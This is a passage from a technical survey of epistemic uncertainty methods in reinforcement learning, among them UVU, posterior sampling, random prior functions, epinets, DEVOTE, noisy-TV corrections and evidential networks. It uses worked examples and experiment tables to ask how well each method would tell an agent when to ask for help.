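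Suppose the policy passes through two familiar states and then takes an action that is missing from the data. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9, and let $g$ be 3, 2 and 4 at these three points. The artificial rewards for the two known transitions are $3 - 1.8 = 1.2$ and $2 - 3.6 = -1.6$. The network $u$ is not trained on the unknown action and happens to output 1 there.

| | Fixed network $g$ | Learned network $u$ | Squared error |
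|---|---|---|---|
| First state | 3 | 1.2 + 0.9 × (−0.7) = 0.57 | 5.90 |
| Second state | 2 | −1.6 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.7 | 7.29 |
| Unknown action | 4 | 1 | 9 |

The error of 3 at the unknown action becomes 2.7 one step earlier and 2.43 two steps earlier. RND could have an error of zero in both familiar states. If the data covered the whole path, $u$ would match $g$ everywhere and the UVU score would be zero.

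For infinitely wide networks, Zanger and colleagues prove that half of the expected squared error between $u$ and $g$ equals the variance of an ensemble of value networks with independent targets. The factor of one half is needed because $u$ and $g$ both start from random weights, and the squared difference between two independent draws is on average twice the variance. They also show that $M$ output heads give an estimate as precise as $M+1$ separate networks. The proof assumes a fixed policy and dataset, infinitely small training steps, and conditions that keep temporal-difference learning stable.

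In Zanger and colleagues' formula, the starting weights of infinitely wide networks still affect predictions away from the data, so the variance there is generally above zero. Kirsch, by contrast, suggests that such networks all become the same function whatever their starting weights, which would leave no disagreement. The observed rewards affect only the mean prediction, not the variance. At infinite width, then, neither UVU nor an ensemble whose members share all their data can detect that a value rests on a few noisy rewards.

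### Rejecting tasks the agent cannot do

Zanger and colleagues tested UVU in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. Each grid has four doors of different colours, and the agent must open the door of a given colour. Each success earns a reward of 1 and moves the agent to a random place. An episode lasts 50 steps.

The agents learned from recordings of another agent, which acted expertly when the correct door was in the south or west wall but let a fixed random network choose its actions when the door was in the north or east wall. The recordings therefore include most combinations of grid and task but lack the good behaviour that some of them require, so checking whether the starting state is familiar is not enough to find the difficult tasks.

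Before each episode, an agent saw the grid and had to reject four of six possible colours. It rejected the four colours with the highest uncertainty for its preferred first action, then received one of the remaining two as its task. The ensembles in this test were bootstrapped DQNs with randomised prior functions, which add a fixed random function to each network. The table gives the average return for three of the six maximum grid sizes.

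| How the agent chose what to reject | Size 5 | Size 7 | Size 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.50 | 4.58 | 3.39 |
| Sum of RND errors | 3.94 | 2.66 | 2.25 |
| Sum of RND errors, plus the current error | 10.41 | 8.12 | 5.64 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 8.69 | 6.61 | 4.64 |
| Ensemble of 15 | 10.50 | 8.49 | 6.09 |
| Ensemble of 35 | 10.58 | 8.75 | 6.53 |
| UVU | 10.54 | 8.73 | 6.72 |

UVU and the ensemble of 35 networks performed about equally well, and both roughly doubled the return of random rejection. An ensemble of three was clearly too small. The plain sum of RND errors did worse than random rejection, probably because it never includes the error of an untried action and so can rate a badly covered task as safe. Adding the current error directly to the estimate recovered most of the lost performance, but this version still did worse than UVU on the larger grids.

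UVU achieved this by training two networks, an ordinary value network and a learner with 512 heads, and keeping a third fixed. The best ensemble trained 35 value networks. Zanger and colleagues report that UVU needs substantially less computation than large ensembles.

This experiment resembles deferral more closely than the exploration and maze experiments do, because the agent has to recognise in advance what it can't do well. But every agent had to reject exactly four tasks, so the experiment measures only how well a score ranks the tasks. A deployed agent would also need a threshold for rejecting tasks, since it might face six that it can do, or none.

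## Posterior sampling

In a small problem, an agent can calculate its epistemic uncertainty exactly. It starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over all the environments it might be in, and updates this distribution with Bayes' rule as data arrives. The updated distribution is the posterior. Strens (2000), in *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that an agent keep such a posterior and draw from it to decide how to act. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, analysed the resulting method:

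1. At the start of an episode, the agent draws one environment from its posterior.
2. It computes the best policy for that environment and follows it until the episode ends.
3. It updates the posterior with the rewards and transitions it observed.

An untried action looks excellent in some of the sampled environments, so the agent eventually tries it. If the action turns out to be poor, it looks excellent in fewer and fewer samples.

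### One draw or many

Suppose an action either succeeds, for a return of 1, or fails, for a return of 0, with an unknown probability of success $p$. Before trying it, the agent considers every value of $p$ equally likely. This prior is the Beta(1, 1) distribution, and after $k$ successes and $m$ failures the posterior is Beta($1+k$, $1+m$). The variance of a Beta($a$, $b$) distribution is

$$\frac{ab}{(a+b)^2(a+b+1)} .$$

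For the untried action, the variance of $p$ is $1/12$, or 0.083. After 50 successes in 100 trials, the posterior is Beta(51, 51), with a variance of 0.0024. If the true probability is one half, the variance of the outcome stays at 0.25 throughout. The agent's forecast of the next outcome is also 50% before and after the trials, so only the variance of $p$ reflects what the agent has learned.

A single draw does not show this variance, because a value of 0.52 is unremarkable for both the untried action and the practised one. To decide when to ask for help, the agent needs many draws and a measure of their spread. Here the variances differ by a factor of 34, so even ten or twenty draws would usually be enough to tell them apart.

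Acting on a single draw is useful for exploration but risky in deployment, because the agent can be most likely to gamble on an action when it knows least about it. If the alternative is a certain return of 0.6, the agent picks the action whenever it draws a $p$ above 0.6, which happens 40% of the time when the action is untried and about 2% of the time after the 100 trials.

The spread also depends on which value the agent computes in each drawn environment. Suppose a corridor leads to two doors, one of which hides a reward of 1, and the posterior gives each door equal probability. If the agent computes the best possible value, the corridor is worth 1 in every draw (ignoring discounting), because the best policy for each drawn environment opens the door with the reward. The variance is therefore zero. If the agent evaluates one fixed policy, such as taking the left door, the value is 1 in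 half of the draws and 0 in the rest, so the variance is 0.25. To estimate whether it can succeed without help, the agent should evaluate the policy it would actually follow.

### Random priors for value networks

Computing exact posteriors over environments is impractical in the large problems that deep networks handle. *Posterior Sampling for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) approximates posterior sampling while still learning a model of the environment. Another approach randomises the value estimates directly. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) explains that uncertainty about an action's value then appears as variance between the sampled estimates.

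For simple models, an agent can produce exact posterior draws by training on deliberately noisy data, as Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show. Suppose the returns of an action follow a normal distribution with variance 36, and the prior for their average is also normal with variance 36. To produce one draw, the agent takes a random guess from the prior and adds fresh noise of variance 36 to each of the $n$ returns it has observed. It then averages the guess and the noisy returns. The average has $n+1$ terms, each with its own random part, so the variance between draws is

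$$\frac{(n+1)\times 36}{(n+1)^2} = \frac{36}{n+1},$$

which is exactly the posterior variance. It is 36 for an untried action, 9 after three trials and 0.36 after 99.

To imitate this with neural networks, Osband and colleagues gave each member of an ensemble a fixed random network $p_k$, called a prior function, and trained another network $f_k$ so that the sum fits the data:

$$Q_k(s,a) = f_k(s,a) + p_k(s,a).$$

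In familiar states, $f_k$ learns to compensate for $p_k$ and the members agree, but the differences between the prior functions should remain in unfamiliar states. Without prior functions, an ensemble that has only received rewards of zero may learn to predict zero everywhere, so its members agree even about states they were not trained on.

Prior functions greatly improved exploration. In a grid where only one of $2^N$ sequences of moves earns a reward, bootstrapped DQN with prior functions needed a number of episodes that grew roughly as $N^3$, up to the largest grid, 60 by 60. Versions without prior functions failed on large grids. The agent with prior functions was also the only one to earn a positive score on a task that required swinging up a pole and balancing it, with a penalty for every movement. Osband and colleagues describe their results for linear models as sanity checks rather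 than a guarantee for deep networks. The experiments measured how well the agents learned, not whether the spread between ensemble members matched the errors in their value estimates.

### Epistemic neural networks

Training and running many networks takes a lot of compute. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, instead give a single network an extra random input $z$, called the epistemic index. Each value of $z$ selects a different plausible prediction, so the agent can measure its uncertainty by varying $z$ while keeping the state fixed.

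They judge such networks by joint predictions, which are forecasts of several outcomes at once. In the Beta example, the forecast for one trial is 50% for both actions. The chance of two successes in a row is the square of the mean of $p$ plus the variance of $p$, which is $0.25 + 0.083 = 0.333$ for the untried action and 0.252 for the practised one. The forecasts differ because one success with the untried action makes a second much more likely, whereas trials of the practised action are predicted to be nearly independent. Osband and colleagues prove that a network can forecast single outcomes well and still support decisions no better than random guessing, but that good joint forecasts lead to nearly optimal decisions.

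Their design, the epinet, adds a small network to a large one that may already be trained:

$$f(x,z) = \mu(x) + \sigma^{L}(x,z) + \sigma^{P}(x,z).$$

Here $\mu$ is the large network, $\sigma^L$ is a small trainable network, and $\sigma^P$ is a fixed random one that acts as the prior function. The agent runs the large network once per input and repeats only the small ones. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a classifier with an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer parameters than two of those networks combined.

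*Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (Lu, Osband and colleagues, 2022) reports a harder test of the same classifiers, using photographs that belonged to none of the 1,000 classes. The epinet was slightly better than a single network or an ensemble at telling these unfamiliar images from familiar ones, but not much better than chance. The single networks and ensembles were on average more confident about the unfamiliar images than about the familiar ones. Lu and colleagues conclude that the epinet needs a stronger prior. However, they scored each image by its highest class probability after averaging over $z$, which discards the differences between predictions made with different values of $z$. The test therefore does not show whether those differences would have revealed the unfamiliar images.

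### The uncertainty Bellman equation

An agent may also need to know that a familiar state leads to unfamiliar ones. Some methods lose this information. Suppose a state always leads to a second state without any reward, and the agent's belief about the second state's value, $Y$, has a mean of 5 and a variance of 16. Ignoring discounting, its belief about the first state's value, $X$, should be the same. If training treats $X$ and $Y$ as independent and minimises their expected squared difference, the loss is

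$$\mathbb{E}\big[(X-Y)^2\big] = (\mu_X - 5)^2 + \sigma_X^2 + 16 .$$

The loss is smallest when $\mu_X = 5$ and $\sigma_X^2 = 0$, so the agent becomes certain about the first state while it is still uncertain about the second. Osband and colleagues note in the paper on prior functions that most methods using variational inference, a common way of approximating posteriors, trained agents with this loss. Bootstrapped DQN avoids the problem by using independent targets.

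O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, instead pass the variance back explicitly. With discounting, their equation is

$$u(s,a) = \nu(s,a) + \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[u(s',a')\big].$$

The local uncertainty, $\nu$, reflects how little the agent knows about the immediate reward and the next state. Under common assumptions, its upper limit is inversely proportional to the number of visits. The discount factor appears as $\gamma^2$ because multiplying a quantity by $\gamma$ multiplies its variance by $\gamma^2$. If the local uncertainty is 0.1, the uncertainty at the next step is 4 and $\gamma$ is 0.95, then $u = 0.1 + 0.9025 \times 4 = 3.71$.

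O'Donoghue and colleagues prove, for the undiscounted version, that $u$ is at least the posterior variance of the Q-value. The proof assumes a fixed policy, a finite number of states, bounded rewards and episodes that never revisit a state. Where the proof applies, a trigger based on $u$ would err towards asking for help unnecessarily.

The equation adds variances rather than standard deviations. Over ten steps with independent rewards, each with a variance of 0.01, the total variance is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.32. Many exploration methods add the standard deviations instead, which gives 1.0. An agent that used this sum as its trigger score would overestimate its uncertainty on long routes and ask for help too often.

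For Atari games, O'Donoghue and colleagues trained a second output of a DQN to predict $u$, and estimated $\nu$ from the features in the network's last layer. The agent beat a DQN with ordinary random exploration on 51 of 57 games. O'Donoghue and colleagues call this version a heuristic because it breaks several assumptions of the proof.

Both estimates could be too low in the states where an agent most needs help. As with heads on shared layers, $\nu$ will be low for the fast car if the network's features don't distinguish it from a slow one. The network that predicts $u$ is trained on familiar states, and nothing forces its output to be high elsewhere. Zanger and colleagues list such underestimation as an open problem with this approach.

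### DEVOTE

Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, studied why deep versions of these methods work on some tasks and fail on others. They found three causes and built an agent, DEVOTE, with a fix for each.

The first problem is that uncertainty disappears in gaps between clusters of data. Diaz-Bone and colleagues trained an ensemble of ten networks and an epistemic neural network with a standard random prior on three clusters of points along a line. Both became confident between the clusters, where their predictions were inaccurate. The prior functions were almost straight lines, which the trainable network can easily cancel. Suppose a straight prior function equals 3 at $x=1$ and 11 at $x=9$, where the data lie. The trainable network learns −3 and −11 to compensate. If it is also straight between those points, it outputs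 −7 at $x=5$, where the prior function equals 7. Their sum is then zero in the middle of the gap, as it is for every other straight prior function.

Their repair is a prior function made of many random waves:

$$g(x,z) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{m}}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos(\omega_{z,i}\cdot x + b_{z,i}).$$

A length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly the function varies. Its values at two points have a correlation of about 0.61 if the points are $\ell$ apart and 0.01 if they are $3\ell$ apart. Cancelling the function at the data points therefore no longer cancels it in a wide gap between them.

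They compared the priors on eight standard regression datasets. In each, they withheld the middle third of the data along one input and treated it as unfamiliar. The AUROC measures how well the uncertainty separated familiar points from unfamiliar ones with unusually large errors. The correlation is between uncertainty and error size.

| Method | AUROC, eight datasets | Correlation with error, eight datasets | Correlation with error, synthetic data |
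|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped ensemble | 0.734 | 0.304 | 0.410 |
| Standard random prior | 0.749 | 0.177 | 0.393 |
| Wave prior, $\ell = 0.25$ | 0.844 | 0.176 | 0.596 |
| Wave prior, $\ell = 0.5$ | 0.802 | 0.191 | 0.681 |

The wave prior was best at finding the gaps, but on the eight datasets the ensemble's uncertainty followed the size of the errors more closely. This may be because the networks with priors estimated uncertainty without using the labels, so their scores depended only on where the data lay, not on how hard the function was to learn there.

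The second problem arises when an agent with a prior function uses temporal-difference learning. The trainable network then learns as if the reward were

$$\tilde r = r + \gamma\, g(s',a',z) - g(s,a,z).$$

If the true reward is 0, $\gamma$ is 0.95, and the prior function is −1 at the current step and 4 at the next, the network trains on a reward of $0.95 \times 4 - (-1) = 4.8$. The prior adds noise to the learning target, and temporal-difference learning spreads the resulting errors to other states.

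DEVOTE separates the two signals by splitting the Q-value into four parts:

$$Q(s,a,z) = b(s,a) + c(s,a,z) + g(s,a,z) + h(s,a,z).$$

The network $b$ learns the average value from the real rewards, and $c$ learns to cancel the prior function $g$ by training towards $-g(s,a,z)$. In unfamiliar states, $c$ usually fails to cancel $g$, so $c+g$ leaves a residual. The network $h$ learns the discounted sum of future residuals, using $\gamma(c+g+h)$ at the next step as its target. Diaz-Bone and colleagues call this temporal uncertainty difference (TUD) learning. The uncertainty score is the standard deviation of $Q$ across values of $z$.

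Neither $c$ nor $h$ trains on rewards, so random rewards can't raise the score. But this also means the score can't reflect how few rewards an estimate is based on. UVU has the same limitation.

To test TUD learning as a measure of uncertainty, they froze two partly trained policies, one for swinging up a pole and one for a simulated running robot, and trained only the value networks for two million steps. For each task, they checked the networks at 120 states against actual returns, averaged over 16 runs from each state. They counted the third of these states most similar to those the policy visited as familiar, and the least similar third as unfamiliar.

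On the pole task, TUD learning gave a higher AUROC and a higher correlation between uncertainty and value error than ordinary temporal-difference learning with the same prior, at every length scale from 0.5 to 10. Ordinary learning gave nearly the same uncertainty in familiar and unfamiliar states. On the robot task, TUD learning improved both measures at length scales of 2.5 or more, but not consistently below that. Both methods still predicted values poorly in some unfamiliar states. These experiments test a value network's uncertainty directly, but they cover only two tasks with three training runs each, and they leave out the middle third of states, which makes detection easier.

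The third problem is that the agent's networks gradually lose the ability to adapt, while what counts as novel keeps changing as the agent learns. This affects exploration more than the score itself. DEVOTE therefore periodically moves the weights of $h$ and of its exploring policy partway towards new random values. Without these resets, the agent stopped exploring a U-shaped maze before reaching the other arm.

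The full agent covered more ground than four competing methods in a spiral maze and with the running robot, and matched the best of them on a grid. It also earned the highest return on two harder tasks, moving a four-legged robot through a maze and controlling a robot arm.

### Wrong priors and regret bounds

A posterior is only as reliable as its prior and model class. An agent with a Beta(99, 1) prior expects an untried action to succeed 99% of the time, with a variance of 0.0001. The agent with the uniform prior still had a variance of 0.0024 after 100 trials, so a variance threshold would not trigger a request for help from the agent with the Beta(99, 1) prior.

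A poor class of models can have the same effect even after plenty of data. Suppose the truck's model gives "go" the same probability of success whatever the speed of the approaching car. With a uniform prior, 95 successes in 100 crossings with slow cars give a posterior mean of 0.94 and a variance of 0.0005. The truck applies these numbers to a fast car too, even if going would certainly cause a collision. It has followed Bayes' rule correctly, but no environment in its posterior has a success rate that depends on speed.

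The length scale plays a similar role in DEVOTE. Suppose the agent knows the exact value of going at 15 m/s. Under the idealised prior that the random waves approximate, almost all of the prior variance at 25 m/s remains with a length scale of 2.5 m/s, but only 4% remains with a length scale of 50 m/s. Diaz-Bone and colleagues chose the length scale for each task by testing which value gave the best exploration, which was 1 in the spiral maze and 7.5 for the running robot. Developers who want to tune a trigger for help this way need examples of unfamiliar situations in advance. Diaz-Bone and colleagues offer no guarantee that the uncertainty is calibrated.

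The mathematical guarantees for posterior sampling concern a different goal. In the 2013 analysis, Osband and colleagues define regret as the reward the agent loses compared with the optimal policy. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $\tau$ steps, they prove that the expected regret over $T$ steps grows no faster than

$$\tau S\sqrt{AT\log(SAT)} .$$

The expected regret is averaged over environments drawn from the agent's prior, so the regret may be much larger in an environment that is very unlikely under that prior. *A Provably Efficient Model-Free Posterior Sampling Method for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves bounds that don't rely on this average, but it is unknown how much computation its posterior draws require.

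Even where such a bound holds, it allows serious errors. If the regret were exactly $\sqrt{T}$, it would reach 1,000 after a million steps. For the truck, where a collision scores 20 points less than a crossing (ignoring discounting), a regret of 1,000 allows 50 collisions. The bound can hold even if the posterior variance isn't high before any of them, and the agent may cause some of them by trying uncertain actions.

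Good exploration doesn't require an accurate posterior. O'Donoghue and colleagues multiplied their estimated standard deviation by 0.01 on every Atari game, a factor they chose by tuning. DEVOTE explored better when $h$ summed the absolute values of the residuals, although the signed residuals preserve the distribution over value functions. By contrast, when an agent uses a threshold to decide whether to ask for help, the size of the score directly affects that decision.

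## Experiments on telling noise from novelty

Many agents explore by predicting their next observation and receiving the prediction error as a bonus on top of the ordinary reward. Suppose such an agent is in a maze with a television that shows a random picture whenever the agent presses a button. The agent can never learn to predict the next picture, so the bonus never shrinks, and pressing the button may bring more reward than looking for the exit. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem.

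*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes an experiment in which a TV of this kind drastically slowed learning in a simulated maze, although with enough training the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently. Prediction errors also persist in environments that aren't random if the network is too simple to learn a pattern or the agent can't observe everything that matters. An agent that asked for help after every surprise would keep asking in front of the TV, even though no expert could predict the next picture either.

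### Subtracting the noise

One remedy is to estimate the noise and subtract it. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, trained a network to predict both the mean $\hat s'$ and the variance $\hat\sigma^2$ of each part of the next observation $s'$. The bonus is then

$$(s'-\hat s')^2 - \eta\,\hat\sigma^2 ,$$

averaged over all parts, where $\eta$ is a weight that the developer chooses.

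Suppose a pixel on the TV is 0 or 10 with equal probability. The network learns to predict a mean of 5 and a variance of 25. The squared error is always 25, so with $\eta = 1$ the bonus is zero. In a new corridor, a pixel is always 10, but the network predicts 5 with a variance of 1. The bonus is 24, and it disappears once the agent learns what the corridor looks like.

In a grid world with four or six rooms, Mavor-Parker and colleagues added an action that filled about half of the agent's view with random values. An agent with the ordinary bonus visited far fewer states as a result, while one with the corrected bonus was almost unaffected. In *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, they added a button that replaced the screen with a random photograph. Without this button, random network distillation (RND) explored better than the corrected bonus, but it got stuck when the button was available.

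RND can fail to tell noise from novelty even though its targets are always the same for the same input. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) explains that RND can learn to recognise a TV that switches between a few pictures, but a TV with an endless supply of new ones could trap the agent forever. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), a PPO agent with RND spent two to four times as long in a room with a noisy TV as an agent that learned by pursuing a goal. An RND score can therefore be low for random outcomes but high for random inputs. A truck that used RND to decide when to ask for help might ask whenever it passed a billboard with a new picture.

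Some games contain a noisy TV by accident. In *Bank Heist*, the banks reappear in random places whenever the player's car moves to another maze, and the agent can't predict when its dynamite will explode. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that a curious agent kept driving between mazes while dropping dynamite. Its game score rose, because banks sometimes appeared on top of the car, but it explored much less of the maze. When they subtracted the predicted variance from the curiosity reward, the agent explored more but its score fell.

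The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the noise. If the network predicts a variance of 25 for the pixel in the new corridor, the bonus is zero and the agent misses the novelty. Mavor-Parker and colleagues warn that variance estimates may be unreliable in unfamiliar states, where an agent most needs to ask for help.

### Learning progress and replay

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, reward the agent for improving its predictions. Their bonus is the logarithm of the error expected from the previous version of the prediction model, minus the logarithm of the current error. If the squared error falls from 4 to 2, the bonus is $\ln 4 - \ln 2 = 0.69$. On a noisy TV, the error stays at about 25, so the bonus is close to zero.

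They tested several methods on a task in which a car has to build momentum to climb a hill. In one version, the agent could take an action that froze the car and returned random observations. The table gives the share of possible positions and speeds each agent visited, averaged over five runs.

| Source of the bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
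| Disagreement between prediction models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Error minus predicted variance | 33.0% | 13.2% |

Learning progress lost the least, but with noise, its lead over the ensemble was within the variation between runs. Subtracting the variance did poorly even without noise, so noise can't be the only reason for its low score. In a separate test with handwritten digits, subtracting the variance took about 400 steps to stop favouring random transitions, while learning progress took about 150 to settle at zero for both kinds of transition.

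Noise also misleads prioritised replay, which favours transitions with large temporal-difference errors. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* replaces the error with the priority

$$p = \tfrac12\ln\!\left(1+\frac{E}{A}\right),$$

where $A$ is the estimated aleatoric variance. $E$ is the ensemble's quantile disagreement plus the squared distance between its average prediction and the observed target.

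In state A from the first section, the return is 1 or 9 and the agent correctly predicts an average of 5. The squared distance between the prediction and the return is always 16, so $E$ is 16 although the agent has nothing left to learn. Dividing by the noise variance, also 16, reduces the priority to 0.35. If the agent predicts 5 with a variance of 1 for an action that always returns 1, $E$ is again 16 but the priority is 1.42. Using $E$ alone as the priority gave unsatisfactory results. On 57 Atari games, with three runs each, the new priority gave a higher median score than the same ensemble with ordinary prioritised replay.

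This division helps an agent choose what to study, but not when to ask for help. Suppose the networks' predictions have a variance of 16 for each of two returns, whose noise variances are 16 and 1. If the squared distance to the target reflects only the noise, $E$ averages 32 and 17, which gives priorities of about 0.55 and 1.45. The noisier return gets the lower priority because the agent would learn less from one more observation of it. An expert who knows the true averages could help equally with either.

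The corrected error, learning progress and the replay priority, like the temporal-difference error, are computed too late to trigger a request for help with the action that produced them. Learning progress also loses its meaning once training has stopped.

### Four estimators on the same agent

Charpentier and colleagues compared scores that are available before the agent acts. They trained a deep Q-network with four kinds of uncertainty estimate on three small tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a two-part arm (Acrobot) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). Each task's state consists of four to eight numbers.

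One estimator used dropout and ran the network 80 times per decision. Another used an ensemble of 80 networks. For both, the epistemic score was the variance between the predicted means.

Deep kernel learning adds a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts values by comparing a new case with stored ones. An encoder network first turns the state into a list of features. For each action, the Gaussian process then measures the similarity, $k$, between these features and 80 stored points, whose positions it learns. Similarity falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance grows. With a single stored point whose value is known exactly, and a prior variance of 1, the variance of a prediction is $1-k^2$, which is 0.19 when $k$ is 0.9 and 0.99 when $k$ is 0.1.

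The posterior network is a type of evidential network. It also starts with an encoder, but then estimates how densely the training data cover the region around the new features. It converts this density into an amount of evidence, $n$, which acts as a number of observations. The final estimate combines the network's prediction, $q$, with a prior guess of 0 that counts as one observation:

$$\frac{n\,q + 1\times 0}{n+1}.$$

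If the network predicts 5, the final estimate is 4.95 when the evidence is 99 and 0.05 when the evidence is 0.01. The prior distribution is very wide, so uncertainty rises as the evidence approaches zero.

Charpentier and colleagues set four requirements, two of which compare ways of choosing actions. With epistemic sampling, the agent draws a plausible average return for each action and takes the action with the highest draw, as in Thompson sampling. With aleatoric sampling, it draws a possible outcome instead of an average, so noisy actions look attractive more often. The table summarises their conclusions.

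| Requirement | Dropout | Ensemble | Deep kernel learning | Posterior network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic uncertainty falls as training continues | No | No | No | Yes |
| Epistemic sampling learns faster than aleatoric sampling | Yes | Yes | No separate estimates | Yes |
| Epistemic uncertainty is higher in very different environments | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Epistemic sampling works better in new environments | Yes | Yes | No separate estimates | Yes |

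The other three estimators' epistemic uncertainty rose during training or did not settle. This may be partly due to the scale of the Q-values. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, Q-values in CartPole can grow from near zero to almost 100. Networks whose predictions differ by 2% of the value would then have a standard deviation of almost 2 late in training, even if their relative error had fallen.

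For the detection test, Charpentier and colleagues replaced every state with random numbers from a normal distribution with variance 1. They compared ten episodes of this noise with ten ordinary ones, using 20 saved versions of the agent from each of five training runs. Deep kernel learning and the posterior network achieved very high AUROCs, while dropout and the ensemble did poorly. Increasing the ensemble from 10 to 80 networks made little difference in CartPole.

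They also gradually disturbed the environments' states, actions or physics. Deep kernel learning and the posterior network consistently became more uncertain as the state disturbance grew. In LunarLander, a mild disturbance made the posterior network more uncertain away from the landing zone, but the craft still avoided crashing. With a disturbance four times as strong, the uncertainty was much higher, especially just before the craft crashed.

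Disturbed actions were the hardest to detect for all four estimators. In LunarLander, for example, a random action sometimes replaced the one the agent had chosen. The estimators' scores depend only on the current state and the proposed action, so they can reflect such a fault only if it leads the agent into unfamiliar states.

### How hard the noise test is

The detection test uses random noise as its novel inputs, and an estimator succeeds if it gives them a high score. But an agent that defers also needs the estimator to give low scores to familiar states with random outcomes, such as the one with the hidden car. CartPole has no such states, because the same action in the same state always has the same result. The missing test is a greater concern for deep kernel learning, which does not separate uncertainty due to novelty from uncertainty due to random outcomes.

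Random states are also easy to recognise. A CartPole episode ends when the pole leans more than 15 degrees, or 0.26 radians. About 79% of draws from a normal distribution with variance 1 are outside that range. A rule that checked only the angle limit would catch about 79% of the noise without false alarms, for an AUROC of about 0.9.

Charpentier and colleagues prove that both successful methods return to their prior uncertainty far from the data. But like the theorem about ReLU networks, the proof covers only states whose size grows without bound, so it does not show whether the methods would detect the fast car. Both methods would miss that car if the encoder gave it nearly the same features as a slow one.

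The poor result for ensembles may not apply to better designs. Charpentier and colleagues describe an ensemble without random prior functions, and Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that the choice of prior strongly affects detection. All the tests also used a single base agent and tasks with very small inputs.

### Do evidential networks measure ignorance?

The posterior network met all four requirements, but several papers dispute that evidential networks measure epistemic uncertainty at all. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, use the example of a learner that estimates a coin's probability of heads, $\theta$. The learner outputs a whole distribution over $\theta$, with mean $m$ and variance $v$. One common evidential loss averages the squared error over this distribution. If $y$ is 1 for heads and 0 for tails,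 the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\theta-y)^2\big] = (m-y)^2 + v .$$

The loss is always smallest when $v=0$, so after one head and one tail, the learner is as certain that $\theta$ is 0.5 as it would be after 500 of each. Bengs and colleagues show that the cross-entropy version, which the original posterior network used, has the same problem.

Evidential methods usually counter this with a penalty that pulls the distribution towards a wide prior. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, prove that many of these methods then train the network towards a target distribution that does not depend on the amount of data. For a fair coin, a uniform prior and a penalty weight of 0.01, the target is Beta(51, 51), which is the correct posterior after 50 heads in 100 tosses. The target is the same whether the data contain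 a thousand tosses or a billion, so the developer's choice of penalty determines how uncertain the network is.

A different loss may not solve the problem. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) conclude that no loss function seems to reward a learner for reporting its epistemic uncertainty faithfully, the way ordinary losses reward accurate probabilities.

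Charpentier and colleagues trained their posterior network with squared error, so the proofs about evidential losses do not directly apply to it. But squared error alone doesn't determine the evidence. For example, a prediction of 5.05 with evidence of 99 and a prediction of 10 with evidence of 1 both give a final estimate of 5. A better defence of the method is that the density estimate has a fixed total, so high density around the training data leaves less for other regions. High uncertainty in unfamiliar states is therefore plausible, but the evidence still isn't a count of observations.

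Another reply is that the methods often work. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) notes that many authors claim state-of-the-art results for these methods, including in out-of-distribution detection. Shen and colleagues accept that the methods can be effective, but regard them as out-of-distribution detectors that estimate uncertainty poorly. Such a detector may be enough for an agent that only has to recognise unfamiliar states, but it could miss a familiar-looking state whose value has been estimated from a few noisy rewards.

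Shen and colleagues also propose a fix. They train several models on resampled data, then train one evidential network to imitate the spread of their predictions. This improved results on the usual tests but required more computation. Bengs and colleagues caution that the data contain no true value of epistemic uncertainty to check any method's estimate against, and that most methods, not just evidential networks, have settings that directly affect how much of it they report.

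### Evidence from exploration

Other experiments judge uncertainty estimates by how well an agent learns when it uses them to explore. In *Echoes of Socratic Doubt*, Stutts, Erricolo and colleagues (2024) combined a distributional agent with evidential outputs and a calibration step that trains the agent's intervals to contain 90% of its learning targets. On five simplified Atari games, with 25 runs each, this agent reached a higher maximum score than the agent of Clements and colleagues in four games and a slightly lower one in the fifth.

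These results provide little evidence about noise or novelty. Stutts and colleagues switched off a standard setting that randomly repeats the agent's previous action, which removed one source of noise. They showed that uncertainty rises outside the training range, but only on a synthetic curve, where the intervals also failed to reach 90% coverage. They acknowledge that the coverage guarantee may fail in reinforcement learning. The learning targets contain the network's own predictions, so an interval can cover the target and still miss the actual return.

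In *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) tested more directly whether separating the two uncertainties helps. Their agent, EDE, adds a multiple of the square root of quantile disagreement to each action's value. They trained it on Procgen, a set of games that generate their own levels, and tested it on new levels. Over five runs, its median score was almost three times that of an ordinary QR-DQN. Exploring with total uncertainty did significantly worse than exploring with epistemic uncertainty alone.

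A small example shows how exploration helps on new levels. An agent learns to reach a goal on a five-by-five grid, always starting from the same corner, and is then tested from a different corner. An agent that explored more of the grid in training already knows what to do there, because fewer states are unfamiliar to it. It succeeds without ever having to recognise an unfamiliar state.

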